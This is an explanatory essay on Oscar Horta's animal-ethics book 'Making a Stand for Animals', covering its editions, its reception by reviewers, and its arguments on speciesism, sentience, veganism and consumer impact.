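# Oscar Horta's "Making a Stand for Animals"

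## The book, its editions and its readers

*Making a Stand for Animals*, by the Spanish moral philosopher and animal activist Oscar Horta, introduces general readers to animal ethics. Routledge published it in 2022, five years after a first version in Spanish. Horta argues that people have no good reason to treat other animals worse than they treat humans, and that they should stop using animals and also help those who live in the wild or will live in the future.

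### Teresa and the opinion polls

Horta begins with the true story of a cow who escaped slaughter in Sicily. In May 2011 brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock, broke out on a farm at Castiglione di Sicilia, and the risk of infection led to a decision to kill her, though she had not fallen ill. She escaped and ran along the river Agrò to the sea near Santa Teresa di Riva, a town more than 25 kilometres from the farm, then swam towards Calabria on the Italian mainland. She covered about a kilometre in three hours before a coast guard crew hauled her aboard their boat, exhausted and still struggling. Back in Sicily she tried to escape again, but she was already roped. Media in Italy and abroad reported the story, the public named her Teresa after the town, and a campaign won her a reprieve. The philosopher Mat Rozas (2023) writes in *Otro paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, a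 review of the second Spanish edition, that she ended up in an animal sanctuary.

Horta writes that a few decades earlier, Teresa would have died like the other cows from her farm, and he takes her reprieve as a sign that attitudes to animals have changed. He grants that one anecdote cannot support such a broad claim, so he also cites opinion polls. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people, up from 25% in 2008. Another 62% thought that animals deserve some protection but that people may still use them for human benefit, and 3% thought they need no protection. In a note, he adds a 2010 survey from Spain, a country that foreigners often associate with bullfighting. Respondents scored their sympathy for social movements from 0 to 10, and animal protection groups received 7.03, compared with 7.48 for human rights groups and 6.28 for environmental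 groups.

Horta warns readers not to rely on such figures. Many people say they care about animals without a clear idea of what caring would involve, and they almost never act on it. If one person in three really believed that animals should have the same rights as humans, he remarks, the situation of animals would be completely different. He does conclude from the polls that people now voice a concern that hardly existed a generation or two ago. The polls support this modest conclusion, but they provide little evidence about whether the 32% would give anything up. Horta returns to the gap between what people say and what they do in his fourth chapter. There he asks readers whether they would order Teresa if a restaurant offered her as the dish of the day, as the legal philosopher Guillermo Lariguet (2019) recounts in *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*.

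Horta thinks concern for animals has grown because people regard defending them as a matter of justice. He rejects the view of some observers that it comes from a fondness for animals and will pass like a fashion. People who help trafficking victims or children in a war zone don't do it as a pastime, and they need not find those they help likeable. They help because others are suffering, and Horta says the same of those who defend animals. He has said that arguments, rather than feelings of empathy, persuaded him to become vegan. Fernando Luna Hernández (2018), in *Un paso adelante en la defensa de los animales*, quotes Horta's underlying reason, which is that pain is always pain. It is bad for whoever undergoes it, and Horta asks why we should mind only when the sufferer is human.

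Horta's argument relies on two terms, speciesism and sentience. He defines speciesism as "discrimination against those who don't belong to a certain species" (quoted from the English edition in Peter Sandøe's 2023 review, also titled *Making a Stand for Animals*). By discrimination he means treating someone worse without justification. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, including good and bad ones such as pleasure and pain.

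### The author and the plan of the book

Horta was born in Vigo, Galicia, in 1974 and teaches moral philosophy at the University of Santiago de Compostela. He finished his doctoral thesis on speciesism there in 2007, and academic readers know him mainly for his papers on that concept and on the suffering of wild animals. He has campaigned for animals since the 1990s and co-founded the organisation Animal Ethics. In Horta, Morgado and Ludolf's *Oscar Horta*, an interview from March 2026, he says that the organisation started in 2013 and that he and his colleagues wanted to work on subjects other defenders of animals were neglecting: speciesism itself, help for wild animals, invertebrates, and the animals of the future. Much of the book's sixth chapter deals with the same subjects.

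Sandøe reports that Horta states two aims in his introduction: to give the reasons for challenging the widespread lack of concern about animals, and to change how people behave towards them on a large scale. Horta considers the second aim by far the harder and gives it more than half the book.

The book has seven chapters. In the first, Horta explains speciesism and answers attempts to justify it. In the second, he argues that sentience is what should count and reviews the evidence for which animals have it. The third describes what happens to animals on farms, in slaughterhouses, in fishing and hunting, and in entertainment. In the fourth, he connects those practices to the reader's purchases and makes the case for veganism, and in the fifth he answers questions and objections about living as a vegan. The sixth covers helping animals, including wild ones, where defenders of animals disagree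 with environmentalists, and the long-term future. The seventh is a brief conclusion with an appeal to act.

### From Madrid to Warsaw bookshops: the editions

The Madrid publisher Plaza y Valdés published the first version, Horta's 237-page *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, in 2017. Axóuxere later published a Galician edition, *Na defensa dos animais*. Its date is slightly uncertain. Luís G. Soto, a philosopher at Horta's university, the University of Santiago de Compostela, gives 2018 in his 2023 review of the English book, also titled *Making a Stand for Animals*, but the university's list of Horta's publications gives 2019. The university's list is the better source to cite, although it can run a year late, since it dates an article from the 2017 volume of the journal *Environmental Ethics* to 2018.

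The second Spanish edition came out in June 2022 at 252 pages, according to Plaza y Valdés's sheet for *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales* (2022), and the English version appeared at the same time. słowo/obraz terytoria later published a Polish translation, *Po stronie zwierząt*, which the bookseller zakupywgodzine.pl lists under *On the Side of Animals*, with a release date of 17 September 2024 and 248 pages. Its first chapter cites a 2023 publication, so at least some of the Polish text is more recent than the English. Horta and colleagues mention that, as of March 2026, he was also planning a Brazilian edition for that year.

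Reviewers describe the English book's relation to the Spanish editions differently. Sandøe calls it Horta's own translation of the 2017 book. Rozas writes that the second Spanish edition, which came out at the same time as the English book, has numerous additions and updates, especially in chapter 6. If both were exactly right, English readers would have the older text, but a rough comparison of page counts suggests they have the newer one. The counts come from Soto's reviews of the English book and of the first Spanish edition (*Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, 2019), which both give the page range of every chapter.

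| Chapter | Spanish, 2017 (pages) | English, 2022 (pages, without notes) | English as a share of Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 2 | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| 3 | 33 | 22 | 67% |
| 4 | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| 5 | 37 | 24 | 65% |
| 6 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The Routledge page holds more text, so the first five chapters take up between a quarter and a third fewer pages in English. Chapter 6 is no shorter. It fills 25 English pages, but would fill about 17 if it had shortened at the same rate, which suggests that Horta expanded it by nearly half. Chapter 7 is too short for a difference of one page to mean much. The English book therefore very probably contains the additions that Rozas describes, and "translation of the 2017 book" describes it only loosely.

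Most of the Spanish-language reviews date from 2018 and 2019 and concern the first edition. Their accounts of the first five chapters probably hold in outline for the English text, but their accounts of chapter 6 may be out of date, and any complaint that Horta leaves out a subject needs checking against the later text. Page numbers also differ. Horta defines sentience on page 45 of the 2017 edition, but page 45 of the English edition is in the notes to chapter 2.

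### Whom Horta is writing for

Horta addresses the reader as "you" throughout. Sandøe considers it a strength, and unusual in the field, that people with no training in philosophy can follow him. The main text is free of technical jargon, and the references are in notes after each chapter, so readers who only want the argument can skip them. Going by the page ranges in Soto, the notes take up about 34 of the 172 pages before the index. In the 2017 edition, Horta put them all at the back.

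The book argues mainly through cases. Each chapter opens with one, and Sandøe puts the number of thought experiments in the English edition at more than 40. Brenda Yesenia Olalde Vázquez (2018), in *Un paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, counted 48 items in the first Spanish edition that Horta labels cases, definitions and comments, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the cases come from the news, like Teresa's, and some from films such as *E.T.* and *Planet of the Apes*.

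The book is written in a plain style but draws on a fair amount of academic philosophy. In *Defendiendo a los animales*, Alejandro Villamor Iglesias (2019), a secondary-school philosophy teacher, points out that the first chapter is based on what Horta's scholarly papers call the argument from species overlap, though Horta doesn't use that name here. Horta also covers disputes that are still live among specialists, such as the one between opponents of speciesism and environmentalists. In a 2019 review, Soto describes the book's method as a deliberation in which the reader takes part, with Horta appealing at each step to what a person of ordinary moral sensibility would accept.

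That method is risky because a reader who does not share the intuition behind a case has little else to go on in the main text. Horta expects a different obstacle. He says in the introduction that the ideas are not hard to understand, but that people resist considering them because they are attached to the way they already think and live.

### Endorsements and reviews

The English edition opens with praise from thirteen people. The best known is Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern debate. He calls the book "a powerful plea for a radical change in our attitudes to animals". Soto lists the other twelve, who include the philosophers Paola Cavalieri, Bob Fischer, Kyle Johannsen and Steve Sapontzis; Steven P. McCulloch, who teaches human-animal studies at Winchester; and the campaigners Jeanette Rowley and Jens Tuider. According to Soto, all thirteen broadly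 agree that Horta writes clearly and persuasively and brings new subjects into the field. Johannsen, who has written a book on wild animals, credits Horta with the first book of its kind to take wild animals' suffering seriously. McCulloch compares the book to *Animal Liberation* and is the one who concedes that not everyone will accept its conclusions.

Publishers use such endorsements to sell books, and Routledge collected these mostly from people who already shared the cause. Tuider is international director of ProVeg, an organisation that promotes plant-based eating, and Rowley founded the International Vegan Rights Alliance. The warmest recommendation comes from Horta's own organisation, Animal Ethics. In its announcement, *Making a stand for animals*, it names this as the book to choose if you could read only one about animals. It also promised a free copy to American donors who gave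 20 dollars or more.

Reviewers in Spanish-language journals were nearly as warm. Luna Hernández praises Horta for turning philosophical language into everyday language. Olalde Vázquez uses the book as a starting point for a survey of animal law. Villamor Iglesias considers it a worthy successor to *Animal Liberation* and would make it compulsory reading in secondary schools. Rozas considers the second edition an excellent introduction that also has something to offer readers who know the field, because few other books cover wild animals, the far future and the effectiveness of activism.

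Lariguet's review differs from the others in substance, though hardly in tone. He ranks Horta among the best moral philosophers in Spain and ends by urging readers not to miss the book. But he opens by remarking dryly that, if he has understood the book correctly, he is immoral, and he puts eight groups of questions to Horta, on topics ranging from medical experiments to whether one can ask the poor to be vegan. His review is the most useful of those in Spanish for readers who want to know where the book's arguments might fail.

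Soto's two reviews are favourable, but their praise deserves somewhat less weight because he supervised Horta's doctoral thesis. Both reviews also appeared in *Agora*, the philosophy journal of the university where he and Horta work. These connections don't make his account of the book's contents unreliable, and his page ranges are useful.

The most critical review is Sandøe's, in *Animal Welfare*, a journal whose readers are mostly scientists. Sandøe works on animal ethics at the University of Copenhagen and describes himself as more of a philosopher than an activist. He likes the book's simple, challenging thought experiments and considers Horta's earlier research on wild animals an important contribution. But he complains that Horta too often argues as an activist rather than a philosopher. In his view, Horta exaggerates how badly people treat farm animals and dogs, uses scientific evidence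 selectively or not at all, passes over small reforms, and moralises near the end. Sandøe thinks the book would have been better, and more convincing to people who work with animals, if Horta had taken on the harder cases. He expects it to be a culture shock for many of his colleagues and to confirm their prejudices about philosophers and activists. He still recommends it to them, provided they take a deep breath first and keep an open mind.

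## The Planet of the Apes example: why species should not decide who counts

Horta opens his first chapter with a variation on *Planet of the Apes*. In it, the descendants of today's humans still look human but have evolved minds like those of today's chimpanzees, while the descendants of chimpanzees have evolved minds like ours. The future chimpanzees hunt, cage and exploit humans, much as humans now do to chimpanzees. Horta writes that most people who watch the films disapprove of this treatment and think the few chimpanzees who oppose it act justly. Many of the same people support the present use of animals. These attitudes seem contradictory to Horta, and he spends the chapter asking whether anything could justify them.

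The example separates two things that normally go together, being human and being intelligent. The chimpanzees would be doing nothing wrong if greater intelligence gave a species the right to use others, or if each species could put its own members first, a view that Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, calls indexical speciesism. A viewer who condemns the chimpanzees must therefore reject both defences. She could still hold that everyone, chimpanzees included, ought to favour humans, but she would have to explain what makes humans special once they have lost their intelligence. The films are weaker evidence than Horta's version of the story because the main captive in the 1968 original is an astronaut who can reason and talk, which may be why viewers sympathise with him.

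### Four defences of putting humans first

Rozas sorts the defences that Horta rejects into four kinds. The simplest is that humans matter more by definition, or "just because" they are human. Horta replies that this defence gives no reason, and that a racist could defend racism the same way. He also offers two arguments that species does not matter in itself.

Horta asks readers to imagine a row with their mother at the head, their grandmother behind her, then their great-grandmother, and so on. After about 150 kilometres, the row reaches an ancestor they share with chimpanzees. At half a metre each, that makes some 300,000 mothers, each very like her own daughter. If they were all alive, Horta asks, where would we draw the line between those we respect and those we don't? In a note to *Teresa ucieka, by ratować swoje życie*, the opening extract of the Polish edition, he adds that extinct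 species such as *Homo erectus* were human too, since *homo* is Latin for "human". The thought experiment proves less than it may seem to, because small steps can connect very different things. Children become adults gradually, for example, but adults still differ from children. Horta says that he has stronger reasons.

Horta takes examples from fiction. Most people are glad when the teenagers rescue E.T., although humans might have benefited from experimenting on him. They also care about hobbits, Spock, Pinocchio, Bambi and the androids of *Westworld*. None of these characters is human, and Horta says we care because all of them can feel and suffer. But nearly all of them can also talk and make plans, including Bambi in the film. The stories therefore show that someone need not be human to matter, but not whether being able to feel is enough.

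A more common defence appeals to superior capacities such as intelligence, and Horta answers it with the argument from species overlap, set out below. He responds in a similar way to the appeal to special relationships, which says that humans feel a sympathy for one another that they do not feel for animals. As Rozas reports, Horta replies that this is false because humans do terrible things to each other in wars and genocides, and many feel great affection for particular animals, as Teresa's case shows. Others appeal to power, saying that humans may do what they like to animals because they can. In an article on speciesism for Oxford Public Philosophy, Horta points out that an orphaned baby with nobody to care for it has no power either.

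The last defence appeals to something that nobody can test, such as a soul or the favour of a god. Horta objects that we can't know whether only humans have these things, and that religions such as Hinduism and Jainism teach respect for animals. In his 2010 paper he calls such defences question-begging. A believer might disagree because they have other grounds, such as scripture, but they would still need to explain why the lack of a soul makes an animal's pain matter less.

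### The argument from species overlap

Horta does not number the steps of his main argument in the book, but they run as follows:

1. If the lack of some capacity or relationship justifies treating an animal worse, it also justifies treating a human who lacks it worse.
2. Whatever testable capacity or relationship anyone proposes, some humans lack it.
3. So if that lack justifies what people now do to animals, it justifies doing the same to those humans.
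4. Doing the same to those humans is not justified.
5. So that lack does not justify what people now do to animals.

Newborn babies lack intelligence in the sense of abstract thought and language, and so do some people with brain injuries and some who were born with severe cognitive disabilities. If lacking it justified confining and killing pigs for food, it would also justify confining and killing these people. If the standard were lowered until every human met it, many animals would meet it too. Horta adds that intelligence comes in degrees, and that some animals have more of it than some humans do.

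A defender of speciesism can avoid the argument's conclusion by accepting that humans without the capacity count for less. Consistency alone does not rule this out, and Rozas rejects it only because it is so hard to believe. Most readers will agree with him. A defender can also say that one must either have the capacity or be human. In his article, Horta tests each half of such combinations separately. The first half fails because of the overlap, and the second repeats the "just because" defence.

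Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases, as Sandøe does in his review. Horta dislikes the name because people who lack a capacity are no less human than anyone else, and because the argument covers relationships as well as capacities. In 2010 he traced the idea back through Jeremy Bentham and David Hume to the third-century philosopher Porphyry.

### Kagan's reply: what one could have become

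The American philosopher Shelly Kagan challenges the first premise by suggesting that a human who lacks intelligence may differ from a pig who lacks it, because the human could have had it. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, writes that he long found Peter Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. He argues that most of us are "modal personists" rather than speciesists. A person, in this sense, is roughly a rational and self-aware being, whether human or not, and a modal person is someone who could have been one. Modal personists give extra weight to both. Kagan is not confident that anyone can defend this view adequately, but he thinks it deserves consideration.

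Kagan can also explain the stories Horta relies on. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, the Uehiro Centre's report on a lecture by Kagan, gives his example of Superman, whom nobody considers less important because he belongs to another species. On Kagan's account, we care about Superman and E.T. because they are persons, so our concern for them need not extend to pigs.

One kind of case does favour Kagan. Suppose a single pill could give normal human intelligence to either a pig or a human whose abilities matched the pig's. Many people would give it to the human, because it would cure the human's disability but merely improve a healthy pig. This shows at most that missing out on a normal human life is a special misfortune, not that the pig's pain matters less than the same pain in the human.

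Kagan's view also has trouble accounting for the humans it is most meant to protect. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, grants in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) that someone who is already a person can survive with severe cognitive impairment. But he denies that this helps Kagan's case for a human whose genes never allowed a brain that could support a person's mental life. It is far from clear that this individual could have been a person. If Kagan considers what someone could have been with different genes, he needs a reason to exclude larger changes that might also turn a pig into a person. McMahan also argues from his own theory of personal identity, which he admits is controversial.

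On a related view, you count for more if the typical adults of your species are persons. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that this view is not speciesism, but that defenders of natural law ethics have long held it and critics have long answered them. Horta answers in his article that the view ends up as another "just because". That is too quick, since its defenders do give a reason, which is what typical members of the species can do. But they don't explain why the abilities of others should determine how much my pain matters. Horta's opening example is also a problem for the view. In his version of *Planet of the Apes*, typical chimpanzees are persons and typical humans are not, so anyone who holds this view must conclude that the captive humans count for less.

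Kagan later defended a hierarchy in which a harm to a typical human is worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, denies that our intuitions about Kagan's thought experiments support this hierarchy. The dispute is still open, but even if Kagan is right, an animal's suffering counts for something, and a defender of farming would have to show that it counts for very little.

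### Is speciesism wrong by definition?

Horta calls worse treatment speciesist only when it is unjustified. The philosopher François Jaquet objects that this makes speciesism wrong by definition. On Horta's definition, debating whether speciesism is justified would make as little sense as debating whether murder is legal, since "murder" means illegal killing. Yet philosophers do debate whether speciesism is justified, so Jaquet concludes that they use the word neutrally. He argues, partly by analogy with racism, that they should keep doing so.

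The book's wording is open to this objection. A few lines after defining speciesism, Horta asks whether it is acceptable, and by his own definition the answer can only be no. His argument survives because he can rephrase the question. In his 2010 paper, he uses "anthropocentrism" to mean treating nonhumans worse, with or without a good reason, and then asks whether there is a good reason. If there were, he says, favouring humans would not be speciesist, just as it is not sexist to offer gynaecological care only to women. A reader can replace "speciesism" with "treating animals worse" throughout chapter 1 without losing any of the reasoning.

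*Speciesism and Speciescentrism* (Albersmeier, 2021) agrees with Horta that "speciesism" should condemn what it describes, and proposes "speciescentrism" as the neutral term. Albersmeier argues that almost everyone thinks some ways of treating animals are wrong, so almost everyone needs a word that condemns them. Some people also call themselves racists, and nobody takes that as a reason to make "racism" neutral. This is a good case for having two words, but a reader who is told that speciesism is wrong still has to work out which practices are speciesist. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025) defends the common view among animal ethicists that most people are speciesists, which Kagan had denied.

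### Why sentience counts

After rejecting reasons for leaving animals out, Horta argues in chapter 2 that they should count because they are sentient. In an example Villamor Iglesias recounts, kicking a child is wrong because it hurts the child, regardless of how intelligent the child is or how fond of the child we are. A kick also hurts a pigeon or a pig. Rozas reports that in a later chapter Horta compares moral consideration to medical care. It would be absurd to treat only patients with a medical degree, since patients are owed treatment because they are ill.

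These examples rely on what Horta calls the argument from relevance. When we decide whom to take into account, we are deciding whose benefits and harms should guide our actions. Only a sentient being can be better or worse off in its own experience, so sentience is the relevant test. In 2010 Horta conceded that this argument assumes that what matters morally should depend on what makes benefit and harm possible. Most people will accept the argument as a reason to give animals *some* weight. To show that equal suffering deserves equal weight, Horta also has to show that nothing else justifies giving animals' suffering less weight, which is why the dispute with Kagan matters.

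Lariguet suspects that rationality is the more basic criterion, because only rational beings can extend morality beyond their own kind. But as the medical example shows, one may need reason to have duties without needing it to be owed them, just as a doctor needs training and a patient does not. Lariguet also offers a counterexample, people with CIPA, a rare genetic condition that leaves them unable to feel pain. These people are still sentient in Horta's sense, which does not require the ability to feel pain. They can be happy, lonely or afraid, and an injury they do not feel can still spoil their lives.

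Horta also asks readers to choose a world without knowing whether they will be human. He adapts this from the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. In the 2017 edition, according to Lariguet, the chance of being an animal is 50%. Horta says in his article that the true chance would be far higher, because animals greatly outnumber humans. Lariguet wonders whether this is still Rawls's experiment. It probably isn't, but Horta only needs people to choose without favouring themselves, and they can reason on behalf of beings who can't.

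### How far sentience reaches

Horta gives three kinds of evidence that animals are sentient. Animals behave as if in pain when injured, feelings would have helped their ancestors survive, and their nervous systems resemble ours in relevant ways. He cites the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, in which a group of scientists stated that many animals have the neural basis of consciousness. He also describes an experiment in which rats stopped eating once they noticed that each attempt to eat gave other rats an electric shock. Sandøe reports that Horta includes all vertebrates and many invertebrates, and that he recommends caution where the evidence is unclear, which means including most insects. Horta excludes sponges, which have no nervous system.

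The evidence is strong for mammals and birds but much weaker for insects. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* summarises an influential 1984 review by the entomologist C. H. Eisemann, who concluded that insects' nervous systems were too simple and too different for them to feel pain. Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience*, a review of the neuroscience by Horta's own organisation, acknowledges that researchers have done relatively little work on the question.

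More recent discussion has made the question more precise. In *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs*, Harris and Moore (2024) interview Barrett, an insect researcher, about whether insects have nerve cells that detect damage, whether their brains combine those signals with other information, and how they respond to painkillers. Such tests go further than watching an insect pull away from heat, which could be a reflex. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* adds that feelings would help any mobile animal weigh risks against opportunities, and that insects are good models for studying pain. Neither point is conclusive, since a signal could guide an animal's choices without the animal feeling anything. Together they make it harder to dismiss insects as Eisemann did, but they support Horta's caution more than a flat claim that insects suffer.

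Horta's definition of sentience is also a problem because it covers experiences of any kind. DeGrazia, a philosopher who surveys the evidence on animals from mammals to insects, reserves the word for *pleasant or unpleasant* experience and considers whether insects might be conscious without being sentient. An insect that had visual experiences but never felt good or bad would count as sentient under Horta's definition, although nothing we did could make it feel worse. His argument from relevance therefore needs DeGrazia's narrower definition.

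Lariguet also asks whether Horta reads too much into the dances by which honeybees direct each other to food. Horta writes that bees "interpret" the dances, which suggests intention. If that word is too strong, their claim to consideration is not weakened, because Horta's criterion is feeling, not intention. But the dances would then be poor evidence of feeling, and the tests with damage and painkillers are a more direct way to check for it. Lariguet raises the case of machines too, and Horta's criterion would include any that could feel.

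### The child and the cow

In the 2017 edition, Horta asks whether one should save a cow or a crab and answers that it depends on the case. Lariguet, impatient with this answer, changes the example to a child and a cow in a fire and asks whether it would be wrong to save the child. If it would not be wrong, he thinks, interests come in degrees and are not equal.

But equal consideration means giving equal weight to *equal* interests. If death harms both the child and the cow, as Horta believes, the child will usually lose a longer life, more relationships and more plans. We can therefore save the child without giving the cow's interests less weight because of her species. Cases where the human has less to lose are harder. If a pig is in worse pain than a man and there is only one dose of painkiller, equal consideration favours giving it to the pig. Many people will find that unacceptable,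 and Horta can only reply that if both patients were human, they would need to justify objecting to treating the one in worse pain.

Lariguet suggests that closeness to our own kind may properly count. Something like this is plausible for rescues, since a mother may save her own child before a stranger's. But she may not take the stranger's organs to save her child, so even if we may rescue our own first, it doesn't follow that we may use others.

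Medical research is therefore a harder test than the fire. Lariguet notes that the 2017 book does not discuss it, and Sandøe's summary of the English chapter on exploitation mentions only entertainment, food and clothing. Horta does consider someone starving in a desert who could survive by eating an animal, but he sets the case aside because it is unlike our ordinary choices. Lariguet answers that experiments on rats to treat Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease are like the desert case if there is no other way to find a cure. The argument from species overlap would require Horta to ask whether we would do the same experiments on humans with similar mental capacities. We would not, so his principles appear to forbid the experiments however much patients would suffer without them, which is a serious consequence to consider before accepting the argument.

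### Respect or rights

Lariguet noticed that in the 2017 book Horta writes of respecting animals, not of their rights. He thinks Horta chose this wording to avoid the objection that only beings with dignity can have rights. He then asks whether the difference is real. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that if I owe you a duty, you have a corresponding right against me. Horta thinks we owe duties to animals themselves, so in this sense he is committed to animal rights whether or not he uses the term.

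Horta's use of "respect" instead of "rights" still lets readers who distrust talk of rights follow the argument, and "respect" covers more than most people mean by rights. In his article, Horta imagines a vegan who never harms animals but gives money only to help humans, because she believes our own species should always come first. She may violate no animal's rights, but Horta calls her view speciesist.

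Routledge's publicity changed in the same direction. Routledge first described the book as an argument for "equal rights" for all species, in wording preserved in a German library catalogue, and later as an argument for "equal consideration and respect". The later wording fits the book better. Horta's 2010 paper compares two patients who are equally ill, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. A hospital that considers them equally will give them different treatments. Similarly, a hen has no use for many of the rights a human needs.

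## The red button example: from farming to veganism

In chapter 4, Horta turns from principles to what his readers eat and buy. He asks them to imagine a world full of red buttons that anyone can press at any time. Each press gives you a pleasant sensation and makes at least one animal suffer terribly and die. Most people press the buttons often, and you have done so for as long as you can remember, though you know some people refuse. There are also blue buttons, which give a very similar sensation and harm no animals. People who press the red ones say the blue sensation, though pleasant, "is not really the same". Horta then asks whether it would be OK to press the red buttons. Animal Ethics reprints the passage from the English edition.

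Rozas explains the red button as a metaphor for using animals as resources, most commonly by eating them. The blue buttons stand for plant-based food and other substitutes, and the people who refuse to press the red button represent vegans. In Horta's example, pressing it is also a lifelong habit that nearly everyone shares, to show readers that neither habit nor popularity would excuse it.

Few people will defend pressing the red buttons, so the argument depends on how closely doing so resembles buying meat. One difference is that meat provides nourishment as well as pleasure, and some people have no good substitute within reach. Another is that no real diet is as harmless as pressing the blue buttons, because growing wheat or soya kills mice and insects. This is a weaker defence of eating meat than it may seem, since farm animals eat crops too. The most important difference is that someone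 who presses a button kills an animal directly, while a shopper pays for one that somebody else has already killed.

Horta offers another case to readers who find that distance reassuring. As Lariguet retells it, you order broccoli, Greek yogurt and pork for a dinner with friends. A supermarket employee brings the broccoli and yogurt, but because the pig farm has been on strike for a month, he also brings a live piglet, a knife and an apron. Many people who eat pork would refuse to kill the piglet. Their refusal is weak evidence that buying pork is wrong, since most of us would also refuse to take out a friend's appendix, and we don't object to surgery. But anyone who thinks it would be *wrong* to kill the piglet in the kitchen cannot make it right by paying someone to do it elsewhere.

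### Can one purchase make a difference?

Villamor Iglesias reports that Horta uses an example from the British philosopher Jonathan Glover to answer a shopper who objects that the chicken on the shelf is already dead, and that the shop will order just as many next week whether she buys it or not. The example is very probably the bandit story in Glover's 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers still lose their lunch, but each bandit can say that he has harmed no one because nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that when a hundred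 such acts together make a noticeable difference, each person who commits one has caused a hundredth of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

The story is not a close match for buying chicken. Glover applies his principle to harms that come in degrees, such as a power cut that lasts slightly longer for every heater people leave on. He accepts that when there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, a vote that does not decide the result has no effect on it. Buying chicken is more like voting, because shops and farms deal in batches.

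Horta has to answer Shelly Kagan's defence of modal personism, but another of Kagan's arguments supports him here. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher calls the farm when he has sold 25 birds, so 24 out of 25 sales don't trigger an order. A shopper can't tell whether her purchase will trigger one, but she has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be ordered, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken (1/25 × 25 = 1). Suppliers and farms work in larger batches, which make each purchase less likely to trigger an order but make the triggered order larger. More generally, if *n* purchases together cause harm *B* and pleasure *g*, the expected harm of each is *B*/*n* and the pleasure is *g*/*n*. If the harm outweighs the pleasure for the whole group, it also does so for each buyer.

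The real effect is probably less than one chicken per chicken bought. When some people stop buying, the price may fall and lead others to buy more, and shops that throw away unsold meat may not reduce their orders by the full amount. These factors reduce the expected harm but don't eliminate it. A shopper could ignore that harm only if she had good reason to think her purchase would not be the trigger.

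Katz argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that a purchase contributes causally to a harm even when it makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. Katz acknowledges that this does not explain why so small a contribution should matter. Kagan's calculation does, at least for people who judge acts by their expected results.

Horta also expects vegans to influence others. In Luna Hernández's summary, vegans show that people can live without animal products, lead others to question speciesism, and make small changes that add up. Glover describes similar effects in politics, where a party that gains votes looks more likely to win and so attracts more voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, explains what Glover calls a "size illusion". Saving one person seems trivial beside a famine, but it matters no less to that person. Similarly,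 sparing ten chickens a year can seem pointless only because farms raise billions.

### Nine hours for a bite of chicken

Horta calculates what he calls the real cost of a plate of chicken. In the 2017 edition, he assumes that a chicken spends 45 days on a farm, could have lived for ten years, and feeds five people, who each take 24 bites over 15 minutes. A table also shows, for a single bite, the months of life lost and the seconds spent eating.

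| Share of the chicken | Time on the farm | Life lost | Time spent eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diner | 9 days | about 2 years | 15 minutes |
| One bite | 9 hours | about 1 month | about 38 seconds |

As Villamor Iglesias explains, Horta expects us to agree that 38 seconds of pleasure could not justify nine hours of suffering if the victim were human. According to Soto, Horta later appeals to the rule that you should not do to others what you would not want them to do to you.

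The calculation counts every hour on the farm as suffering, including the hours a chicken spends asleep. Chickens can live ten years, but most would die sooner. Horta also divides the harm equally among the diners, a kind of accounting that Kagan rejects. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each is credited with five lives, the fifth could claim to have done better by joining them than by saving another person, who died without help. Horta's figures are still reasonable as averages if buying a chicken leads, on average, to about one more being raised.

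It is harder to argue that ordering the dish causes the two lost years. If people buy less chicken, farmers will breed fewer birds rather than let the same number grow old. A diner who orders lentils therefore prevents about nine days of farm life, but doesn't give any chicken two more years. Preventing those days is good only if they are bad enough that it is better for nobody to live them. Horta believes they often are. Rozas reports that in the second Spanish edition he describes conditions so harmful that many farmed animals would be better off never having existed.

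Horta's calculation overstates what the diner would lose by giving up chicken. It compares the chicken's suffering with all the pleasure of the meal, but she would also enjoy a vegan dish, so she would lose only the extra pleasure of eating chicken. Kagan makes this narrower comparison and assumes that the suffering of a factory-farmed chicken is greater than that extra pleasure.

### Farms, slaughterhouses and Sandøe's corrections

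The argument so far depends on how animals live, which Horta describes in chapter 3. To keep the chapter from becoming encyclopedic, he covers only practices that most people take part in. He discusses hunting, sport fishing, circuses, zoos and aquariums, but gives most space to food. In the 2017 edition, he estimates that slaughterhouses kill about 60 billion animals a year, roughly eight for every person then alive. Villamor Iglesias notes that such figures keep rising. They also leave out fish caught at sea.

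Lariguet summarises Horta's account of ordinary milk production. Farmers take calves from their mothers, which distresses both, and then kill the calves. When the cow's milk begins to run out, they make her pregnant again. After four or five such cycles without a break, she is too exhausted to be useful, and they kill her too. In wool production, Horta writes, shearers work fast and often cut the sheep, and farmers commonly slice strips of skin from the animals' buttocks to prevent maggot infestation. Rozas adds that Horta discusses silk moths and honeybees, and worries that insect farming may grow. Because insects are so small, replacing conventional farm animals with them would mean using far more individuals.

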